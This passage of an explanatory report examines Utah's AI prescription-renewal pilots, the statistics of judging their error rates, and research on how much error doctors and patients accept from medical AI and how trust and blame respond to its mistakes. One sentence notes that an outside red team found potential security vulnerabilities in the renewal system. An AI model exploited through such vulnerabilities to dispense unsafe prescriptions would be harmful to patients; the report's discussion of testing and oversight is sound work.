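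The published agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI and physicians agree, but doesn't specify the rate that would qualify it for phase two. For a newer pilot, the state requires at least 95% agreement. Doctronic would fall short of that threshold if only the first physician's judgment counted, but would meet it on the combined figure.

### What 250 clean cases would prove

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is about 3/250, or 1.2%. This calculation, also used in earlier sections, is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

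For 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%.

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | 26,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 133 |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for ten cases. The true rate may be far below these limits, but a phase one with no serious errors could not show whether the AI makes one such error per 100,000 renewals or 1,000.

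As the first row shows, if only ten of the first 250 patients had taken blood thinners under the original rule, finding no serious errors would have been compatible with a serious error in about a quarter of blood-thinner renewals. Under the new rule, the limit for each group is 1.2%. The limit of 0.13% applies only to the average over all nine groups, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous error rate in one of them.

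Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 125 patients each renew two drugs from the same group, they account for 250 prescriptions, but an unnoticed kidney problem would affect both of a patient's renewals. In the worst case, the 250 prescriptions count as only 125 independent cases, and the limit doubles to 2.4%.

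The calculation's most important weakness is that it covers only errors the reviewers can see. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had collected, so if the woman forgot to mention ibuprofen, they could count her renewal as error-free. Finding such errors would require follow-up, such as blood tests for a random sample of patients a few weeks later or a check of hospital admissions.

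Sampling in phase three would be slow to find rare errors. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error in every 1,000, reviewers checking a 10% sample would take ten months on average to find the first error. By then, about ten patients would have been affected. With a 5% sample, reviewers would take 20 months. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner.

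### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch, and argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise people may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

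The state refused the next day. Its officials replied that practising medical specialists had vetted the plan and that a physician was approving every renewal. This answered the demand for an immediate halt, but not the board's main worry about what would happen once physicians stopped approving every renewal. The officials also said the board should have written its letter in a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a working group.

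The board's clinical argument accurately describes good care, but it may not describe ordinary care. The state focused its reply in May on this point.

### The state's reply

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The office accepts that a record can contain things a pharmacy history can't, such as kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. But it argues that many ordinary renewals are made without this information. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office concludes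 that requiring a full record would hold AI to a standard that several conventional channels don't meet.

This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor, but it's weaker as evidence that the AI is safe. The office concedes part of the problem. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A patient's history also matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot targets. An emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the patient reaches the prescriber, whereas Doctronic may renew a prescription for 90 days and then renew it again.

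The office considered whether to require the record or a free video appointment, encourage them, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose to encourage them, so Doctronic would recommend one or the other by the patient's second visit and record why anyone declined. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the service is for, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

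One of the office's reasons for this choice is weak. The office argues that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo gives kidney tests for metformin and some blood-pressure drugs as examples of what a record adds, and the list includes metformin, lisinopril and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust by blood test.

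The memo also proposes stricter rules for particular drugs:

- **Flecainide**, for irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.
- **Blood thinners** (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) would require questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results, and a physician visit at about 90 days.
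- **Steroids** such as prednisone would require a physician visit at day 60 if the patient takes them long-term, and the AI could not renew short courses.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood-pressure drug, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These rules are sensible, but they single out chlorthalidone, which can lower potassium, and include no equivalent for lisinopril or spironolactone, which can raise it. For the woman in the example, the safeguard is still asking whether she has had her test.

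The office could test its assumption about how the AI compares with ordinary care. It admits that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal. Researchers could mix renewals that Utah clinics had approved in the usual way with the AI's, and ask independent physicians to judge them without knowing which were which. With the patients' full records, the physicians could also see what the clinics and the AI had each missed. If they judged 5% of the clinics' renewals inappropriate and 3% of the AI's, the board's objection would be much weaker.

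The possible benefits need the same scrutiny. Doctronic and the state cite an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, but easier renewals can help only those who stop because they can't get one. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles, including cost. After three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

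### Other critics

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for stronger safeguards and continued physician oversight. The College argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish safety. The five-month results support this argument, because they record physicians' opinions of the decisions but not patient outcomes. The AMA's chief executive had objected in January that a clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk.

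Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she notes that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when such a system errs. She also warns of scope creep, in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to a much larger role than anyone intended. Mello sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, so the state is hearing these concerns from one of its own advisers.

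An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential security vulnerabilities. The state believes that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### The pilots that followed

Utah has since approved two more renewal services, from Legion Health and August AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's service covers psychiatric drugs but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and its AI must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah also lets Expect Fitness use AI to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises, and that the state's new pilots include care after childbirth.

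Utah took its biggest step in October 2026, when it let Nolla Health's AI start treatment rather than continue it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an acne service priced from $4.99 a month. The AI may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults with milder acne who are not pregnant or breastfeeding.

Nolla's first phase is stricter than Doctronic's, because two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To leave that phase, it needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any case that its rules exclude. A serious adverse event would return the service to full physician review.

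The trend in these approvals fits Mello's warning about scope creep, but the state also appears to be learning from the first pilot. The newer agreement sets a numerical pass mark, which Doctronic's agreement lacks, and outside evaluators will review future proposals. Officials told the medical board that they had about 40 more proposals to assess.

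## How much error people accept from a machine

Utah officials chose the 95% pass mark for Nolla's AI. Researchers in several countries have asked doctors and patients what standard they would set for a medical AI. The answers are the most direct test of the National Academy of Medicine's claim that the public has little tolerance for machine error.

### The Swedish survey

The survey in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) is the best of these because it used random samples instead of volunteers. In spring 2025, the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 members of the public across Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three situations and how accurately people handle each one now. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases they would let an AI miss or refer needlessly.

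In the first situation, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer:

| Per 100 patients | Nurse now | Physicians' standard for AI | Public's standard for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred | 84 | at least 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred needlessly | 66 | at most 50 | at most 50 |

The other two situations were sorting patients with sore throats and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In both, physicians and the public again wanted the AI to be more accurate than people are now. Few sore throats are dangerous, so they don't want this only when lives are at stake.

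The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, because a mean of 100 would require every respondent to have demanded perfection. If so, up to half of them may have tolerated some missed emergencies.

Respondents in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* had only moderate trust in AI, and few trusted it highly. Physicians trusted chatbots about as much as the software that now often interprets ECGs. Just over seven in ten physicians had tried a chatbot, but few used one for clinical decisions. About one in ten members of the public had used AI for health advice. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that people have adopted such tools without any agreement on how accurate they need to be.

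Only about 225 physicians and 155 members of the public replied to the survey, and they may have had stronger views on AI than those who didn't. Respondents also saw the nurse's results before they set a standard for the AI, and 84 out of 100 may have surprised anyone who had assumed that nurses miss almost nothing.

Another problem is that the survey compares the AI people would like with the nurse they have. Someone who wants an AI to catch 95 emergencies may want a nurse to catch 95 too. Doctors can also want a lower miss rate for themselves than they have now. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, most would accept missing 0.1% to 1.0% of acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and closely related emergencies), while the estimated current rate is 0.5% to 5.0%. So some of the gap in the Swedish survey would probably remain if the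 questions were about a newly trained nurse.

### The first knee in Copenhagen

To find out whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans, researchers have to ask the same people about both. A radiology department in Copenhagen did this after its new software for grading knee arthritis on X-rays misread the first patient's X-ray on the first day, for no obvious reason. The department had spent almost a year planning how to use the software and had checked it against its own experts with satisfactory results.

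*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's surprise at how sceptical its members became. The patient was in little danger because, although the software sorted patients without immediate supervision, a specialist radiologist or a trained radiographer later read every X-ray.

At a morning conference in February 2022, the team asked staff what error rate they would accept from radiologists and radiographers reporting on knee arthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

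In an earlier test on outside data, the same software had an error rate of 13%, while human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The software was about as accurate as the people, but its error rate was almost double what staff would accept from it. Some of the human readers also had error rates above what staff would accept from humans.

The misreading of the department's first patient was no reason to think that the earlier test had been wrong, because software that is wrong 13% of the time will misread the first X-ray in about one hospital in eight.

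The poll is weak evidence, however. It covered one hospital, and the respondents included secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answer about AI. The finding is also fragile. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who would accept errors in 30% of human readings and 80% of AI readings, and who may well have misunderstood the question. Judging by the published averages and p-value, including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3, and it would probably no longer be statistically significant.

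### As good as the best specialist

In mid-2019, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed 632 eye specialists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand for *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (2021). Of these, 64.1% wanted AI that screens people for disease to be better than the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist make a diagnosis.

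Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked 122 Australian dermatologists in 2024 how well AI should perform. For AI that helps dermatologists make a diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. Only 38% wanted this of AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, and 32% would accept such AI if it were only as good as an average dermatologist, or even the worst.

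Specialists in both surveys were stricter about AI that a specialist would check than about AI for screening, even though the specialist could catch some of its errors. They may have been thinking more about usefulness than safety. An AI no better than the average dermatologist seems to offer a dermatologist little, while in screening the alternative may be no skin check at all. But Zöller and colleagues found with written cases that even a less accurate second opinion can help if its mistakes differ from those of the first.

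Requiring an AI to match the best specialist is odd, because an AI that outperforms 499 of a country's 500 dermatologists would fail, and most patients would go on seeing one of those 499. The best score is also partly luck. If 500 equally skilled dermatologists each judged 100 moles, with an 80% chance of being right about each mole, the top scorer would typically get about 91 right.

Response rates were low in both surveys. They ranged from 5.1% among radiologists and radiation oncologists to 20.4% among eye specialists in the first survey, and the second had a rate of 16.2%. The share of dermatologists who wanted diagnostic AI to match or beat the best dermatologists fell from 63% in 2019 to 52% in 2024, but with so few respondents the fall could be due to chance.

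### Mammograms and forced choices

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where AI was already reading mammograms alongside two radiologists. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Most thought that healthcare technology should not make mistakes, and one said, "It should be a hundred percent."

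Two women reasoned that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, but an error in the software could be systematic and affect far more people. A few others thought it unrealistic to expect perfection from either radiologists or software.

When the interviewer explained that a more sensitive AI would find more cancers but also recall more healthy women, the women interviewed preferred the extra recalls. The public in the Swedish survey had asked for both no missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals, perhaps because they didn't have to choose between them. All the women interviewed would accept AI if at least one radiologist also read the images, and many were willing to accept it if it found more cancers than radiologists do.

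These women probably trusted healthcare more than most people do. The researchers invited 63, and the 16 who agreed were very positive about the screening programme. The interviewer asked directly whether a miss by an AI would differ from one by a doctor, which may have prompted some women to look for a difference.

In a conjoint study, researchers describe services that differ in several features, ask people to rank them or choose between them, and calculate how much each feature affected their choices. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence*, patients cared most about the error rate and about having someone or something check the result. It mattered little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and almost not at all which of the two checked it. Yet several of these patients commented that nobody should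 use AI for this at all.

*Population preferences for performance and explainability* (Ploug et al., 2021) also reports a conjoint survey, using a representative sample of Danish adults. Accuracy was one of six features, but respondents cared most about whether physicians remain responsible, whether the AI's decisions can be explained, and whether the AI has been tested for discrimination. The two studies may disagree about accuracy because they offered different options. If every option in a conjoint study is fairly accurate, accuracy will seem unimportant.

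There is fairly good evidence that people want medical AI to do better than today's doctors and nurses. The evidence that they would accept the same error rate from a human is weaker. It comes mainly from 44 hospital staff and 16 interviews, and the eye patients' choices suggest the opposite.

### What it costs to refuse a better AI

Suppose a telephone service takes 10,000 calls a year about chest pain, and 1,000 of the callers have an emergency. Its nurses are as accurate as the nurse in the Swedish survey, so they miss 160 emergencies and refer 5,940 other callers needlessly. A company offers the service an AI that would miss 100 emergencies and refer 4,500 callers needlessly. All of these numbers except the nurses' accuracy are invented.

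The AI catches 90 of every 100 emergencies, six more than the nurses, and keeps needless referrals within the limit that physicians and the public accept. Physicians would still reject it because it misses five more emergencies per 100 than they allow, and the public would reject it because they allow no misses. If the service turns the AI down, each year 60 more people with an emergency will go without a referral and 1,440 more people will make a needless trip to hospital. If one missed emergency in ten is fatal, six more people will die each year.

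If the service waited three years for a version that catches 95, it would miss 180 emergencies that the first version would have caught. Normally it could use the first version and replace it later, though waiting would make sense if using the first version delayed the second.

The service could also ask the company to lower the AI's threshold. The next table assumes that the AI gives each caller a risk score, and that the scores of callers with and without an emergency form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

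| Who decides | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 160 | 5,940 |
| AI that catches 90% | 100 | 4,500 |
| Same AI, set to catch 95% | 50 | about 5,800 |
| Same AI, set to catch 99% | 10 | about 7,700 |
| Same AI, set to catch 99.9% | 1 | about 8,700 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 9,000 |

At 95%, the AI meets the physicians' standard for missed emergencies and still makes slightly fewer needless referrals than the nurses, but it no longer meets the physicians' limit of 50 in 100 for such referrals. It can meet either requirement, but not both at once.

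The public's demands conflict much more sharply. Raising the share of emergencies that the AI catches from 90% to 95% adds about 26 needless referrals for each additional emergency caught. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 110 for each. The AI can be certain to catch every emergency only if it refers every patient or, as Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg, "just make it say that everyone is sick!" Thousands of extra patients in an emergency department would also delay treatment for people having heart attacks, so trying to catch every emergency by telephone could lead to deaths in the waiting room.

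A better AI would reduce the conflict, because its two curves would overlap less. But some people having a heart attack describe much the same symptoms as people with indigestion, so no threshold can separate the two groups based only on what they say on the phone.

### Who pays for a stricter standard

The refusal harms the callers whom the nurses miss, and those callers are unlikely to know it. Blackstone (2026) makes this argument about mammograms in *AI Reads First*. Two radiologists had told a television station that they wanted AI to take over their paperwork but not the reading of images. Blackstone, a physician, replied that "paperwork never missed a cancer". Blackstone describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which having AI read first led to 29% more cancers found and 44% less reading for radiologists, without increasing false alarms. Radiologists still read the images, so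 the trial is stronger evidence for using AI than for letting it act alone.

Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a machine could be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate than people, and conclude that it does not necessarily have to make fewer errors than they do. Their software handles large numbers of low-risk knee X-rays, which leaves radiologists more time for difficult scans. If radiologists are scarce, finding tumours sooner might justify a few more misgraded knee X-rays.

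The strength of this case depends on how well we know the AI's real error rate. In the telephone example, the 90% catch rate for emergencies is an assumption. A real service would have only test results and would have to decide how far to trust them. There are four main reasons to ask more of a machine than of a nurse, but not all of them justify a margin, meaning that the AI must beat current care by a set amount before anyone uses it.

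### Reasons for a margin

An AI may do worse with real patients than in tests, as Google's AMIE seems to have done when it moved from actors to a real clinic. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* tested eight older tools on heart attacks and found that they sent about 20% of cases to too low a level of care. Patients with unusual symptoms fared worse, especially women. A test with too few such patients would have made the tools look better than they were.

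If the telephone service's AI catches 90% of emergencies in tests but loses eight percentage points in practice, it will catch 82%, which is worse than the nurses' 84%. Before launch, it is therefore sensible to require the AI to beat the nurses in tests by about as much as its performance is expected to drop. This margin becomes unnecessary once the service has enough results from its own callers. If the AI does catch 90% in practice, about 260 emergencies, or roughly three months of calls, would usually be enough to show that it beats the nurses. To make that comparison, the service would have to find out what happened to the callers the AI didn't refer.

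Machine errors may also be harder to catch than human ones. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried that AI would be confidently wrong. A surgeon explained that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually noticeable, for instance from "the uncertainty in their voice", but that a junior doctor might not dare to question a confident machine. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

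If this is true of the system in question, it is a good reason for a margin, and researchers can measure how large the margin should be. Suppose somebody notices half of the nurses' missed emergencies in time to prevent harm, but only a quarter of the AI's. Of the 16 emergencies in every 100 that the nurses miss, eight lead to harm. To do no more harm than the nurses, the AI could miss no more than about 11, so it would need to catch at least 89.

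If the service also expects the AI to catch five fewer in practice than in tests, it should require about 94 in tests. With these invented figures, the Swedish physicians' standard of 95 looks reasonable as a pass mark before launch. The AI in the example would fail at its original setting, but it could pass with a lower threshold and would still refer slightly fewer callers needlessly than the nurses do. This reasoning doesn't support the public's standard of 100.

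The comparison could also favour the AI. Some machine errors are so absurd that anyone would notice them, and an AI whose errors were of this kind could make more errors than the nurses without doing more harm. A vague fear of unknown errors is therefore a reason to look for them, but it can't determine how large a margin should be.

### Reasons for monitoring and for someone to answer

The argument that one flaw can repeat at every site is more about the spread of possible results than the average. Suppose doctors make 100,000 decisions a year, one per patient, and seriously harm 1,000 patients, or 1%. An AI that could replace them would also harm 1,000 on average if it had a 90% chance of harming 500 and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw that would harm 5,500.

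A cautious regulator could refuse the AI until its average was much lower, but monitoring could also lower the average without any improvement in the AI itself. If monitoring revealed the flaw within a month and doctors could then take over again, even the bad outcome would harm about 1,375 people over the year. The average would fall to about 590, well below the doctors' figure. A phased launch would lower it further by exposing fewer patients during the first month. Companies can also correct software everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with 500 doctors who share the same mistaken belief.

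So this argument mainly supports monitoring and a gradual launch. It supports a margin only where monitoring would detect a flaw too late. A cancer that the software misses on a mammogram may not cause symptoms for a year or more, and by then the same flaw could have affected many thousands of women. A margin is also reasonable if the hospital would have no doctors left to take over.

The fourth reason is that nobody seems to answer for a machine's mistakes. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, patients were split over whether AI would make more or fewer errors than doctors, but 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI and 9% disagreed. Physicians' responsibility also came first in the Danish survey. Most of the women in Stockholm expected the radiologist to answer for the result, and some considered AI a tool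 that nobody could hold accountable.

Doctors are less certain about who is responsible. In *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023), breast radiologists in Sweden disagreed about who would be liable, especially if AI read the images alone. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises Parsons and Rodman's view that AI cannot take responsibility for outcomes, however accurate it becomes.

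If they are right, a margin does not meet the objection, because an AI that misses one emergency in 100 is no more answerable than one that misses ten. It would help to have a rule, settled before launch, about who must explain an error to the patient and who must pay for it. Utah's draft law would do part of this by letting patients sue whoever controls the AI. Such a rule would also give a company a financial reason to keep checking its product after the sale. If a telephone service rejected the better AI only because nobody would answer for its errors, 60 more emergencies would go without a referral each year, even though a contract or a statute could make someone answerable.

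## What a machine's error does to trust, blame and use

High standards for medical AI reduce its use only if people act on them. In 2019 Matheny and his co-authors expected this and warned that giving fallible automated tools to an intolerant public would probably bring on another AI winter. Their prediction depends on people abandoning a machine after seeing it make a mistake, and laboratory experiments support that assumption fairly well. Since 2019, however, patients and doctors have taken up AI very quickly, even though many say they don't trust it.

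### Losing confidence after a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments on forecasting, not medicine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 2,367 people in five experiments to bet on either a statistical model's predictions or a person's. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done from details in their applications. Some first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of their own, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

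The model predicted more accurately than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked US states by air traffic. Most people who had not seen the model's record bet on it. Those who had seen it were less likely to, even if they had also seen a person's record. Of the people who saw both records, 83% had seen the model do better.

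In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own results lowered people's confidence in themselves by less, from 2.7 to 2.5, and that difference could be due to chance.

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. If you learn that a model is off by 23 percentile points on average, and don't know how well you would do, you have reason to trust it less. But that can't explain the choices of people who saw both the model's record and their own.

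The participants also learned the right answer immediately after each prediction. If software wrongly renews a prescription, the patient may never find out, and an unnoticed error won't discourage anyone from using the software.

People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger among people it threatens to replace, but they are cautious because they are comparing separate experiments. If they are right, doctors should be more averse to medical AI than patients are.

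### Why an override might build trust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. They told 288 people that a model for predicting pupils' test scores was off by 17.5 percentile points on average, then let most of them choose between the model and their own judgment. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. The share was 76% when people could adjust each prediction by up to ten points, and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 predictions.

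A second experiment, with 816 people, showed that the amount of control hardly mattered as long as people had some. Of those who couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten points or up to five, and 68% of those who could adjust them by only two. In both experiments, people with some control made better predictions because more of them used the model. In a third, people who had been free to adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

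This is the best experimental support for the National Academy of Medicine's claim that the ability to override helps build users' trust. Greater use can outweigh some loss of accuracy, as it can when patients would avoid a service that has no doctor. Suppose doctors are wrong in 10% of cases and an AI is wrong in 5%. If 32% of doctors adopt the AI when they can't override it, the average error rate is 8.4%. If letting them override it raises the error rate among users to 6% but persuades 75% of doctors to use it, the average falls to 7%. The benefit would disappear if overrides raised the error rate among users to almost 7.9%.

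The benefit exists only if doctors are free to refuse the AI. In these experiments, the person with control also had money at stake. In a clinic, the doctor can override the AI but the patient lives with the result, so the experiments better explain why doctors might accept an AI than why patients would. For a patient, the closest equivalent to an override may be the right to ask for a human doctor at any point, which Doctronic's users have.

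A two-point adjustment worked about as well as a ten-point one, which is also worrying. If a token override reassures people as much as a real one, a hospital can't use their trust as evidence that its override works.

### Evidence from medicine

The most direct medical test is an experiment, small in scope, that Samell and Spikseth ran for their master's thesis at the Norwegian School of Economics. They studied how people choose between an AI and a general practitioner, and how a misdiagnosis affects their trust. *No second chance for the machine* (Samell and Spikseth, 2025) reports that participants felt more regret after a misdiagnosis by the AI than after one by the doctor. Samell and Spikseth conclude that people see human errors "as forgivable, but machine mistakes are not". Their article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference, and people who regret relying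 on the AI might still use it again.

Reviews of other research report similar findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw an AI make errors, although its performance was still within the expected range. According to *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, two studies found that patients think people can learn from their mistakes but AI can't, which makes lost trust harder to repair. This belief is partly wrong, since a company can correct its software. Telling patients about the correction might restore some of their trust, much as it might help for a doctor to explain what she now does differently.

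There is better evidence that doctors distrust AI before they have seen it make a mistake. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary infection. Each doctor estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. The researchers told some doctors that the result came from an AI tool and others that it came from a urine dipstick, which family doctors use all the time. They told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

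Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them ignored the AI. If a doctor thinks the chance of infection is 50%, a positive result with that accuracy should raise it to 67%, and a negative result should lower it to 25%. The doctors responded about correctly to positive results from the AI, but too little to negative ones. They were therefore more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick.

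Specialists can be even harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists made a decision, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their reluctance to switch protected them from bad advice, but they missed good advice more than twice as often.

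In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists disregarded correct indications from an AI in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced endoscopists were especially reluctant to trust it. That fits the suggestion that aversion to AI is strongest in people whose judgment it might replace, although experts also have better reasons to trust themselves.

### Blaming the hospital

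In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when medical care harms a patient. In their first study, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, considered an event that involved only AI, only a doctor, or both. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

The second study, with 602 people mainly in the UK and the US, divided the work between doctor and AI in three ways, as described by Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works. In "autonomous" collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In "sequential" collaboration, the AI produces an output, which the doctor then reviews or builds on. In "interactive" collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and works the AI's input into it. The table gives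 average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more blame or a greater likelihood of acting.

| Study | Who was involved | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI only | 5.80 | 5.88 | 5.46 |
| First | Doctor and AI | 5.10 | 5.11 | 4.82 |
| First | Doctor only | 4.67 | 4.57 | 4.23 |
| Second | AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Second | AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
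| Second | AI, then a doctor's review | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Second | Doctor working interactively with AI | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Second | Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

In the first study, all the differences between the three groups were statistically significant. Using AI alongside the doctor raised each rating by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect. Using AI without a doctor raised them by 0.6 to 0.7, a fairly large effect.

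In the second study, people blamed the hospital about as much when a doctor had only limited oversight of the AI as when the AI worked alone, and about as much when a doctor worked interactively with the AI as when the doctor worked alone. Choi and colleagues compared each form of collaboration with AI alone and with a doctor alone, not with the other forms. But the confidence intervals for limited oversight and interactive work don't overlap for blame or complaints, so those differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on legal action is weaker. Its likelihood was lower with interactive work than with AI alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

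The row for "AI, then a doctor's review" matters most for medical policy because this arrangement is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. Its three ratings were slightly but not significantly lower than those for AI alone, and all were significantly higher than those for a doctor alone. If people react the same way to real events, having a doctor approve each of the AI's outputs gives a hospital little protection from blame when something goes wrong.

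These results may not carry over completely to real cases, because the participants were reacting to a description, and many people who say they would sue never do. The questions were about the hospital, so the results also don't show how much people blamed the doctor.

Cambridge Judge suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process rather than as a standalone decision-maker. That is good advice if the doctor makes an independent assessment. But an independent assessment takes the doctor much longer than approving an output, and a hospital could be tempted to call the work collaborative without changing how it is done.

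### What patients leave out

Distrust can also cause errors. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologist Moritz Reis and colleagues in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms. The researchers led them to believe that either a doctor or a chatbot would read the reports. Those written for a chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the patient needed care, and they averaged 229 characters instead of 256. The effect appeared even among people who had the symptoms at the time.

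Reis and colleagues suspect that many people don't bother to describe what is unusual about their case because they believe software can't understand it. People may also leave out details because they doubt the AI's ability or worry about privacy.

A 27-character difference could be the sentence "I also take ibuprofen daily". If 90% of 1,000 hypothetical patients on lisinopril tell a doctor that they also take ibuprofen, and the doctor acts on it 90% of the time, the doctor catches 810 cases. If only 80% tell an AI, and the AI acts on it 95% of the time, it catches 760. The AI acts more reliably on what patients tell it, but it misses 50 more cases because fewer patients mention the ibuprofen.

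This problem wouldn't show up in tests with written cases or scripted actors. It might help explain why AI sometimes does worse with real patients than in tests, though Reis and colleagues didn't compare the two.

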